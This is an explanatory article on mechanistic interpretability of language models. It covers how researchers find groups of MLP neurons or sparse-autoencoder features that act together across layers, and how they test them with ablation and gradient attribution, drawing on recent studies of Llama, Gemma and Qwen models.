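# Finding groups of neurons that fire together across the layers of a neural network, and testing what they do

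## Neurons, layers and what it means to fire together

Artificial neural networks compute through layers of small arithmetic units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Training adjusts the weights between neurons until the network performs well, but does not record what each one does. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs, tries to work this out afterwards. Some of its methods look for groups of neurons, often in several layers, that become active or influential on the same inputs. In a language model, one such group might make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". For all these methods, it is still an open question when we can infer what neurons do from their membership in a group.

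### Inside a transformer layer

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer does this in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. With $r$ for the residual stream at one token and $\ell$ for the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step,

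$$r^{\text{mid}}_{\ell} = r_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}, \qquad r_{\ell} = r^{\text{mid}}_{\ell} + \sum_u n_{\ell,u}\, w^{\text{out}}_{\ell,u}, \qquad n_{\ell,u} = g\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_{\ell,u}\cdot r^{\text{mid}}_{\ell}\right).$$

Each $u$ is one MLP neuron. Its input weights $w^{\text{in}}$ describe a direction in the residual stream, and the dot product measures how far the stream points in that direction. The nonlinear function $g$ is then applied to the dot product; the simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation $n$, a single number per token. The neuron then adds its output weights $w^{\text{out}}$, multiplied by $n$, to the stream. Many recent models, including the Llama 3 family, use a gated version in which the activation is the product of two terms, each computed from a separate dot product with the stream, and can be negative.

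Firing means something different for an MLP neuron than for a brain cell. Researchers call an MLP neuron active when its activation is above some threshold or among the largest in its layer, and they choose the cut-off.

One reason to study these neurons rather than the individual entries of the residual stream is that the stream's axes are arbitrary. Rotating those axes and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from the stream changes the entries but not what the network computes. This doesn't generally work inside the MLP, because the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately. Interpretability researchers therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it more likely, but not certain, that a single neuron has a meaning.

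In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count 86,016 MLP neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. All 32 layers together contain about 459,000 neurons, which form more than 100 billion pairs.

### Two neurons and one prediction

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for each vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Since every layer only adds to the stream, neurons in distant layers can contribute to the same logit. They can do so in two ways, which a toy network illustrates.

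In this example, the stream has two entries and there is no attention. On the token "an", the first entry is 2 and the second starts at 0. The logit of "apple" equals the final value of the second entry, and the only other candidate, "pear", has a fixed logit of 0. Neuron A, in layer 1, reads the first entry and adds its activation to the second. Neuron B, in layer 2, adds 1.5 times its activation to the second entry. Both neurons use ReLU. In one version of the network, B also reads the first entry, so A and B work in parallel. In the other, B reads the second entry, which contains A's output, so they form a chain.

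| Neurons removed | Logit of "apple", side by side | Logit of "apple", chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

With nothing removed, A and B each have activation 2 in both versions, and they would also match each other for any other value of the first entry. A record of activity, however long, therefore can't show which version a network is, but removing A can. In the chain, A adds 5 points to the logit, 2 directly and 3 through B. These are called the direct and indirect effects, and their sum is the total effect.

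Something like this chain appears in real models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a strong estimated influence on the answer and hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six sets, most of them spread over several layers, with roles such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. This is expected if later neurons take the state as their input, although the sorting into sets relied on human judgement.

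### Active on the same token, active in the same text

Co-activation means that two or more neurons are active together, but "together" can mean at least two things. A neuron in an early layer might be active only on colour words, and one in a later layer only on names of animals.

| Text | Colour neuron active on | Animal neuron active on |
|---|---|---|
| The black cat slept. | black | cat |
| A white horse ran. | white | horse |
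| Prices rose again. | – | – |
| The meeting ended early. | – | – |

Both neurons are active in the first two sentences and neither is active in the last two, but they are never active on the same token. A method that averages each neuron's activation over a whole text will put them in one group, while a method that compares activations token by token will keep them apart.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that when activations are averaged over French passages, a neuron for French nouns looks the same as one for French verbs. So neurons grouped at the text level may share only the kind of text they respond to. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups neurons at this level, using their activations over samples of instruction text, and includes neurons from all layers of three Qwen2.5 models.

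Counting by token can also miss neurons that take part in the same computation but are active on different tokens. For example, attention can carry what the colour neuron wrote at "black" forward to "cat". Shilov and colleagues, who look only at the last token of each prompt, give the example of "2+5=". Some neurons may process the two numbers at their own tokens while others add them at the equals sign, and a search confined to the last token cannot link them.

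### Why single neurons are often not enough

Researchers study groups of neurons partly because many individual neurons do not stand for just one thing. Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron that is active on six short word sequences with nothing obvious in common. A neuron that is active on several seemingly unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word only if changing the neuron's activation also alters the model's behaviour on each of those kinds of input. Individual neurons can also be hard to explain briefly. In an early attempt to label neurons automatically, GPT-4 found short explanations that captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

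The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

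Features interfere with one another when a space holds more of them than it has dimensions. If five features are represented by arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.31, so one feature at full strength looks like each of its neighbours at about a third of full strength. As long as features are rare, two of them seldom occur at once, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can filter out much of the interference. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

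In an MLP, this means that one feature is spread across several neurons and that one neuron responds to several features. A single neuron's activation is therefore ambiguous, but several neurons active together may identify the feature. For example, if one neuron responds to recipes and legal terms, another responds to recipes and chess, and both are active on the same token, recipes are the likely reason. Gurnee and colleagues found such combinations in the early layers of the Pythia models, where small sets of polysemantic neurons jointly represented particular word combinations. In the middle layers, they found neurons that each seemed to represent one broad property, such as the text being Python code, though they did not think their methods could establish that a neuron has only one meaning.

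Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose in networks that had enough neurons for all their features. The case for groups survives either way, because it rests on the ambiguity of the single neuron and not on its cause. (Another response to the same ambiguity is to give up neurons for sparse autoencoder features, directions that a separate network learns from the activations.)

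### Measuring influence

To test whether a neuron matters, researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its activation during a run and letting the later layers compute with the new value. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's average over many texts, or its value on another input, such as the same sentence with a plural subject. Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting activations to zero can push a network into a state that normal text never produces, so some of the damage may come from that unusual state rather than from losing the neuron's original value.

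A common measure of the damage is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $q$ after the ablation:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose a model completes "a cup of" with "tea", "coffee" or "water", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an ablation changes these to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.18. A slight shift from the original probabilities to 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12 would give 0.006, and a large one to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 would give 1.70. Identical distributions give zero.

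By that scale, Shilov and colleagues found large effects for the article "an". When they removed six neurons, one from each of six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the median divergence on prompts ending in "an" was 4.99. Removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. They then switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers and removed the six in different combinations. The mean divergence was 4.56 when all six were removed, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 when any single one was.

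The side-by-side version of the toy network shows a milder form of this behaviour. The probability of "apple" is 0.99 with both neurons in place, 0.95 without A, 0.88 without B and 0.5 without either. When one logit is well above the others, removing a single contribution to it can lower the probability only slightly. Anyone who tested such neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters much.

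Ablation is also slow, because each neuron or group needs a separate run. Gradients give a faster estimate. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every neuron, and multiplying it by the neuron's activation estimates how much the output would fall if that neuron were set to zero. For neuron A in the toy chain, the gradient of the logit is 2.5 and the activation is 2, so the estimate is 5, which equals the drop in the logit shown in the table.

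That agreement depends on the logit changing linearly as A falls to zero. Probabilities don't change linearly. For the side-by-side pair, multiplying slope by activation and summing over both neurons gives a predicted drop of about 0.03 in the probability of "apple" when both are ablated, but the actual drop is 0.49. Gradients are good for choosing candidates from hundreds of thousands of neurons, but the candidates still need to be tested by ablation.

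### What counts as a group

Neuroscientists have long looked for groups of cells that act together. In 1949, Donald Hebb proposed that when a set of brain cells is repeatedly active at the same time, the connections among them grow stronger and the set becomes a cell assembly. Activity in part of the assembly can then set off the rest, which *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* calls pattern completion. The term "cell assembly" has never had a fixed definition. According to *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, researchers have used it for anything from exactly simultaneous spikes to slow joint changes in average firing rate. This difference is similar to the one between token-level and text-level co-activation.

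Hebb's idea survives in the slogan "cells that fire together, wire together". *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* observes that the slogan has both a functional side (firing together) and a structural side (being wired together). In a transformer, either can occur without the other. Its weights come from gradient descent on prediction errors, which has no rule that strengthens the link between two neurons because they were active at the same moment. Work on language models nevertheless uses the word "group" for sets of neurons identified from quite different kinds of evidence.

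**Neurons active together** have high activations on the same tokens or the same texts. Finding them requires only ordinary runs of the model. But a highly active neuron can write in a direction that nothing later in the network reads, so activity alone does not show that a neuron affects the output.

**Neurons influential together** have large effects on the same predictions, as measured by gradients or ablation. In a comparison by Shilov and colleagues, groups formed from activation size alone passed a set of ablation tests on fewer than 3% of prompts, while groups formed from activation times gradient passed on almost 10%. Groups chosen for influence have an advantage in tests of influence, but the gap also shows that much activity makes little difference to the next token. Joint influence doesn't show how the neurons are arranged, since A and B in the toy network are influential together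 whether they work side by side or in a chain.

Two neurons are **strongly connected by weights** when one's output direction lines up with the other's input direction. The dot product $w^{\text{in}}_B \cdot w^{\text{out}}_A$ measures the direct link between a neuron A and a neuron B in a later layer. In the toy network, it is 1 for the chain and 0 for the side-by-side pair. Computing it doesn't require running the model on any text, so it doesn't show when A is active, and a strong link carries nothing on inputs where A is inactive. The link may also be negative, in which case activity in A tends to suppress B, and the two neurons may rarely be active on the same token despite their close connection.

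## Choosing what to group: neurons or learned features

Researchers first have to decide what to group. Most work on language models uses either hidden MLP neurons or features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Some studies, including one that applies independent component analysis, use the entries of the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream, and call those neurons too. The choice affects how large the groups are and what an ablation removes.

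### Preferred axes

Unlike the residual stream, the hidden neurons of an MLP have preferred axes (a privileged basis). Suppose two hidden neurons have dot products of 3 and −1 with the stream. ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives 2.83 and 1.41. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. The later layers now receive −1 times the second neuron's output weights, when they should receive nothing from it. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect what the layer computes, but almost any other change of axes does.

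The MLP's output is added to the residual stream, so its axes are as arbitrary as the stream's. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 14,336 hidden neurons of a layer write a vector with 4,096 entries, each a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. For example, if two neurons both have activation 1 and their output weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), together they write (2, 0). The first entry mixes the two neurons, and the second is zero even though both are active.

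A group of hidden neurons is a set of distinct parts, so ablating it removes only what those neurons write. Ablating a group of output entries instead removes a little of what every neuron writes. Rotating the residual stream would also change the groups of output entries without changing what the network computes.

### Positive and negative activations

Gated neurons are harder to read than those with ReLU. In the common SwiGLU version, the activation is

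$$n = \text{Swish}(w^{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w^{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the rescaled residual stream. Swish is close to $z$ for large positive values and slightly negative for negative ones, never falling below about −0.28. The gate term and the input term can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases.

| Gate: $w^{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ | Input: $w^{\text{in}}\cdot x$ | Activation |
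|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

Positive and negative activations can thus each arise in two quite different situations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output weights point towards the token "again". Over about 20 million tokens, its gate was positive and its input negative in 67.7% of cases. This is surprising because the neuron's gate and input vectors resemble each other and both point away from "again", so the two terms would be expected to have the same sign most of the time. The strongest examples of this combination usually came just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "later". Both terms were negative in 17.34% of cases, and this was the only combination whose strongest examples clearly concerned "again", often right after "once". A list of the neuron's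 largest positive activations would have missed this, because those occur when both terms are positive, where Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern.

One neuron may belong in two groups, one for when its activation is positive and one for when it is negative. Shilov and colleagues score neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, so a neuron is the same node in their graph whatever the sign of its activation. If it works with one set of neurons when positive and another when negative, the graph will link it to both.

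Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two units, one per sign of the activation. Their reasoning applies to strong activations, where the gate is well above zero and Swish has almost no effect. Writing $g$ for the gate term and $u$ for the input term, the activation is then close to

$$g\,u = \tfrac14\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right].$$

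The neuron's activation is strongly positive when the residual stream lies along the sum of the two weight vectors and strongly negative when it lies along their difference, so each half of the neuron has one preferred direction. Splitting the neuron by sign doesn't separate all four sign combinations of the two terms, because the activation is also positive when both terms are negative. Swish is small for negative inputs, so a threshold on activation size would probably discard many of these cases.

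### Features from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on vectors recorded at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. It converts each vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = g\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

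Here $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The SAE is trained to make $\hat{x}$ accurate while keeping few entries of $f$ non-zero. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Since the SAE learns these directions, it can work on the residual stream, where single entries mean little.

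Individual features are often easier to interpret than individual neurons, but grouping features can still be useful. An SAE usually covers a single layer, so it doesn't link a feature for China in layer 3 to one in layer 10. A concept can also be split among several features of the same layer.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group features from all layers using only a few prompts. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and existing SAEs with 16,384 features for each layer's residual stream. For each fact they wrote a prompt with three solved examples, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by "The capital city of China is". The method has four steps:

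1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token of the prompt.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, along with any features left without a link.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as one component.

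Two features are linked if they activate on the same tokens within one prompt, and this criterion is strict. In a prompt of 30 tokens, two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1. If one of them is also equally active on a second token, the correlation falls to 0.69 and they are no longer linked. Such a short text can't show that two features usually activate together, so the evidence for a component has to come from other prompts and from interventions.

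The main China component was identical for questions about the capital and the currency, and the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few links. For countries and translations, Deng and colleagues therefore kept only the features that recurred across prompts. A concept component contains the features shared by the prompts for all its relations, and a relation component contains those shared by the prompts for all its concepts.

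### Removing and swapping components

The experiments used three tasks that the model already solved without errors: naming the capital, currency and main language of 10 countries; translating 11 English words into Spanish, French and German; and applying five operations to 8 verbs (synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalisation and first letter). Deng and colleagues call the country, word or verb the "concept" and the thing asked about it the "relation".

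Two or three components per prompt typically had much larger effects than the others when ablated. After "The capital city of China is", the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, the top predictions were capitals of other countries, with "Madrid" at 39%, followed by Warsaw and Rome. Without the capital component, the leading tokens were "the", "China" and "Beijing", all at 12% or less.

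To test whether components could also produce an answer, Deng and colleagues ablated one that matched the question and amplified another. They amplified a component by raising its features by a fraction of their highest activation during data collection. The questions had new wording and no solved examples. When asked for China's main language with the China component ablated and the Nigeria component amplified, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%. They could also change both the country and the attribute at once. A question about China's currency then led to "Abuja", Nigeria's capital, with a probability of 70%. The table gives the share of answers that matched the amplified components.

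| Replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

These are best-case figures, because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that worked best on the same questions. Only a narrow range of strengths works well. For replacing countries, success was 96% at a strength of 0.10, 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. The method extracts components automatically, but people picked which ones to use. They judged country components by the answers the model gave after ablation, and for the other tasks they merged several components that seemed relevant. Automatic descriptions of the features helped little. For example, no component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

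The method also failed on part of the verb task, where replacing the relation with synonym, antonym or past tense never succeeded. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such broad relations, citing earlier work that found the antonym and past-tense relations there. Ablating verb components also lowered accuracy on country facts to 73% and on translation to 64%, while ablating country components left the verb task at 100% and translation at 93%.

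For country facts, whole components did better than the single feature with the largest effect, which achieved 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. This supports grouping, although the single feature achieved most of what whole components did. Results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

Concept and relation components occupied different parts of the network. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, as did all the word and verb components. Some, such as those for China and "love", continued through nearly all layers, but those for Nigeria and "red" were mostly in the early and middle layers. Relation components for countries and translation languages were mainly in the last quarter to half of the network. Relation components for the verb task covered more of the network, but were also denser in later layers.

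These SAEs read the residual stream, which carries forward what earlier layers wrote, so a China feature in layer 15 may reflect information that has been there since layer 1. A chain of such features can therefore mean that one piece of information persists, with little new computation along the way. An MLP neuron adds its own contribution to the stream, so a group of neurons over the same layers would be stronger evidence that each layer contributes to the computation.

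### Neurons on subject–verb agreement

Many researchers moved to SAEs because explaining a behaviour seemed to take far more neurons than learned features. Arora and colleagues traced much of that difference to how earlier studies had made the comparison. They used a standard set of sentence beginnings for testing subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The set has four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural versions for finding the important units and 40 more pairs for evaluation.

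For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by attribution score and kept the top ones as the circuit, a small part of the network meant to account for the behaviour. They then set the other units to their average activations. With $m$ for the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)},$$

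where $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when every unit is at its average. If the full model favours "have" by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the fully ablated model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The second measure, completeness, uses the same formula for the model without the circuit, and the ideal value is 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from entries of the MLP output, which earlier comparisons had used to represent neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to preferred axes. This is plausible because one important neuron can spread its contribution over thousands of output entries, all of which the circuit then has to keep. The most important output entries were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the most important hidden neurons were spread more evenly through the network. A search for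 cross-layer groups among output entries could therefore miss much of what the earlier layers do.

Hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, and the attribution method caused this remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two activation values and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers and needs one backward pass. With RelP, neurons and SAE features performed about equally well. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on this task, and about 200 were needed for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

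These counts refer to a neuron at a particular token, so a neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice. Only MLP neurons were candidates, and attention ran as usual. In a larger circuit of 500 such units for sentences like the one about the secretaries, middle-layer neurons at "secretaries" and "near" mostly tracked whether the noun was plural. At "cars", just before the verb, late-layer neurons tracked the form of the upcoming verb. One of the middle-layer neurons had strongly negative activations on plural subjects in English and, less consistently, positive activations on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to", which is a good reason to treat positive and negative activations separately.

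Subject-verb agreement is an easy case because the sentences are short and built from templates, and the model only has to choose between two verb forms. On Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to SAE features, and Arora and colleagues describe them as competitive rather than equal. The agreement result still shows that earlier studies underestimated neurons by measuring them on the wrong axes.

### Are learned features neurons in disguise?

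Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how much learned features add beyond neurons. They studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its input and output directions closely matched those of one neuron, counting the two signs separately.

Across 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up around half of all active features in late layers but were much rarer in early layers. Training also found them more reliably than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, identical except for their random starting weights, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. When each had a million features,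 about 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of these were neuron features.

The low number of matches is a problem for grouping learned features, because a group found with one transcoder may have no counterpart in another. Neurons don't have this problem, since they are part of the model. But at the largest size, slightly more than half of the stable features were not neuron features, so the transcoders found some consistent structure that no single neuron captures.

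Their performance tests also gave mixed results. They reduced each MLP of Gemma 3 4B to its most active neurons, which at first did worse than transcoders. Adding a trained linear correction kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but transcoders still reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Transcoders were also far better at detecting specific word pairs. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen as the best detector was active on the phrase in its strongest example, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features at their strongest activations but less coherent over their whole range, so how polysemantic a neuron looks depends partly on the cut-off for calling it active.

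One of their examples suggests that the two units can describe the same thing. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and none of them stood for red alone. The transcoder had features for red that each combined two to four neurons. Such a feature is, in effect, a small group of neurons within one layer. (Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation builds on this idea by learning features as combinations of a layer's neurons.)

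Other recent work also argues for using neurons. According to Shilov and colleagues, Cammarata (2026) proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising repeatedly across related patterns, so their inputs are more closely related than they look. They also cite Tigges and colleagues (2026), who report sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and short descriptions that predict when neurons are strongly active. That model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in another such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, matched 20.1% of the word pairs, much more than in ordinary models. If this holds for other mixture-of-experts models, neurons may become easier to use as more models adopt the design.

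### Which unit to use

Neurons are available in any model with open weights and need no extra training, whereas Deng and colleagues could only study models that already had published SAEs. Ablating a neuron also directly changes only that neuron, while Deng and colleagues had to replace the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves out whatever the SAE failed to capture. That missing part can matter. When they tried their method on transcoders, they could ablate nearly all the top features for some prompts without changing the answer, and swapping translation languages succeeded in only about 27% of cases. Neurons are therefore the safer starting point for cross-layer groups meant to explain how a model computes its output, particularly in later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 of the most active neurons per layer and treating positive and negative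 activations as separate units.

Learned features are more useful than neurons for narrow concepts, early layers and studies with few prompts. Deng and colleagues needed only a handful of prompts to find a component for China that they could switch off and replace. A polysemantic neuron has several roles, and it usually takes many more texts to tell which of them it shares with the rest of a group. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts for their search. At that scale, choosing the prompts and scoring each neuron become additional problems.

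## Choosing prompts and scoring each neuron

To find neurons that act together, researchers need texts to run through the network and a rule for deciding which neurons took part in each prediction. Both choices limit what a search can find. A search that uses only English text will miss neurons that matter only in German, and a highly active neuron with no effect on the output may count as important under one rule but not another.

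### Task prompts or a mixed corpus

One approach is to write prompts for a task chosen in advance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B computes answers to questions such as which month comes six months after August. The prompts covered every combination of starting point and offset, with offsets of up to two full cycles, for a total of 288 questions about months, 98 about weekdays and 1,152 about hours. They also included sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

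Such prompts have known answers, and researchers can pair them. If two prompts are identical except that one says "August" and the other says "October", any difference in a neuron's activation must come from the month. A neuron with activation 3.0 on one prompt and 2.8 on the other is mostly responding to what the prompts share, such as the wording of the question.

The disadvantage of writing prompts by hand is that someone has to suspect a behaviour first. Shilov and colleagues, who searched ordinary text, found a group of neurons that supports multiplication in problems such as "2*8=", in prime factorisations and in conversions from kilometres to miles. A hand-written list of multiplication problems could easily have left out the conversions. Another group keeps the model from predicting the word "fraction" too often, and probably nobody would think to write prompts to look for that.

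Ordinary text has no matched pairs, so the score has to use a neuron's whole activation instead of a difference between two prompts. This doesn't seem to matter much. When Arora and colleagues repeated their search for subject-verb agreement neurons without pairs, hidden neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than other representations. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compares the two versions of the score on 400 training examples. Both versions ranked the same 50 neurons highest, in the same order, and shared 944 of their top 1,024. Both studies used syntactic tasks, and the two versions may agree less on other tasks.

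Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts. Half came from FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from FineMath (web pages about mathematics). They added five smaller sets of prompts for behaviours that small groups of neurons were already known to support.

| Added set | What the model has to predict | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A determiner, preposition or pronoun in French, German, Spanish or Russian | 99,000 |
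| Language switch | The first token after the text changes language | 29,000 |
| Code | A token at a random place in a source file, in 16 programming languages | 246,000 |
| Quiz questions | The first token of an answer, after several solved examples | 50,000 |
| Memorised text | The next token of a famous passage that the model knows but can't continue from 12 tokens alone, plus control prompts | 46,000 |

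These sets make up less than 5% of the prompts, and more than half of them are code. The sets bring back some of the human judgement that a mixed corpus is meant to avoid, because someone had to expect these behaviours to be worth including.

The method can miss rare behaviours even with ten million prompts. It ignores a pair of neurons unless it selects both on at least five prompts, so it would probably miss a pattern that occurs once in five million. The mix also leans heavily towards English expository prose, and the added grammar set covers only four other languages. Neurons that matter mainly in conversation or fiction may have too few examples to form a group. Shilov and colleagues report that the groups they find are sensitive to the choice of data.

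### One token or a whole text

Shilov and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts what comes next, so every score is tied to one prediction. Averaging over a whole text loses this link and favours neurons that are always slightly active. For example, a neuron with activation 10 on one token of a 200-token text and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.05, while a neuron with activation 0.2 on every token has an average of 0.2. Averages are useful for finding neurons that respond to a topic or a language, but they can miss a neuron that fires strongly at one word.

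For some computations, it is enough to search only at the last token. Feucht and colleagues found that, in questions about months, the number of months to add reaches the last token by layer 15, and the model combines it with the starting month in layer 18. A search at the last token can therefore find the neurons that do the addition, but it would miss any that process "August" at its own position.

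Agreement over a distance causes the same problem. In "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons that track whether "secretaries" is plural are mostly active before the last token, and the restriction excludes influence from those earlier tokens. The search can still find plural neurons in prompts where the noun is the last token and affects the next prediction. For example, one discovered group detects the plural ending in "Finally, some NGOs".

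Gradients don't require this restriction, because one backward pass can score neurons at every token. But the 30 layers that Shilov and colleagues searched contain 430,080 neurons, so scoring every token in a 100-token prompt would produce 43 million scores. A method would also need to decide which tokens in different prompts correspond to each other.

### Activation times gradient

For a prompt $x$, let $\hat{y}$ be the token that the model considers most likely to come next. Shilov and colleagues score neuron $u$ in layer $\ell$ by

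$$a_{\ell,u}(x) = \left|\, n_{\ell,u}(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\partial n_{\ell,u}}\,\right|,$$

where $n$ is the neuron's activation at the last token. The score estimates how much the log probability of the top prediction would change if the activation were set to zero. Because of the absolute value, neurons that oppose the prediction can score as highly as neurons that support it.

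A highly active neuron can score below a weakly active one. Take again the model that completes "a cup of" with "tea", "coffee" or "water", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two neurons in the last layer affect the logits directly. If one unit of a neuron's activation adds $c_i$ to the logit of token $i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\partial n} = c_{\hat{y}} - \sum_i p_i c_i .$$

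The gradient is therefore what the neuron adds to the top token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens' logits.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 0.5 |
| Added to tea, coffee and water per unit of activation | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "tea" after ablation | 0.65 | 0.50 |

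Neuron A is twelve times as active as B, but it raises all three logits by similar amounts, so it hardly changes their relative probabilities. Neuron B raises the logit of "tea" relative to that of "coffee". Ablating A lowers the log probability of "tea" by 0.08, while ablating B lowers it by 0.34. This confirms the ranking, though the estimates are only approximate.

Scores also depend on how confident the model is. With two candidate tokens, the gradient is proportional to one minus the top token's probability, so the same neuron scores 50 times lower when that probability is 0.99 than when it is 0.5. Ranking neurons within each prompt avoids this problem, because confidence scales all of a prompt's scores by the same factor.

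An estimate is the only practical option at this scale, because ablating each of the 430,080 neurons separately on ten million prompts would take about 4.3 trillion runs of the model.

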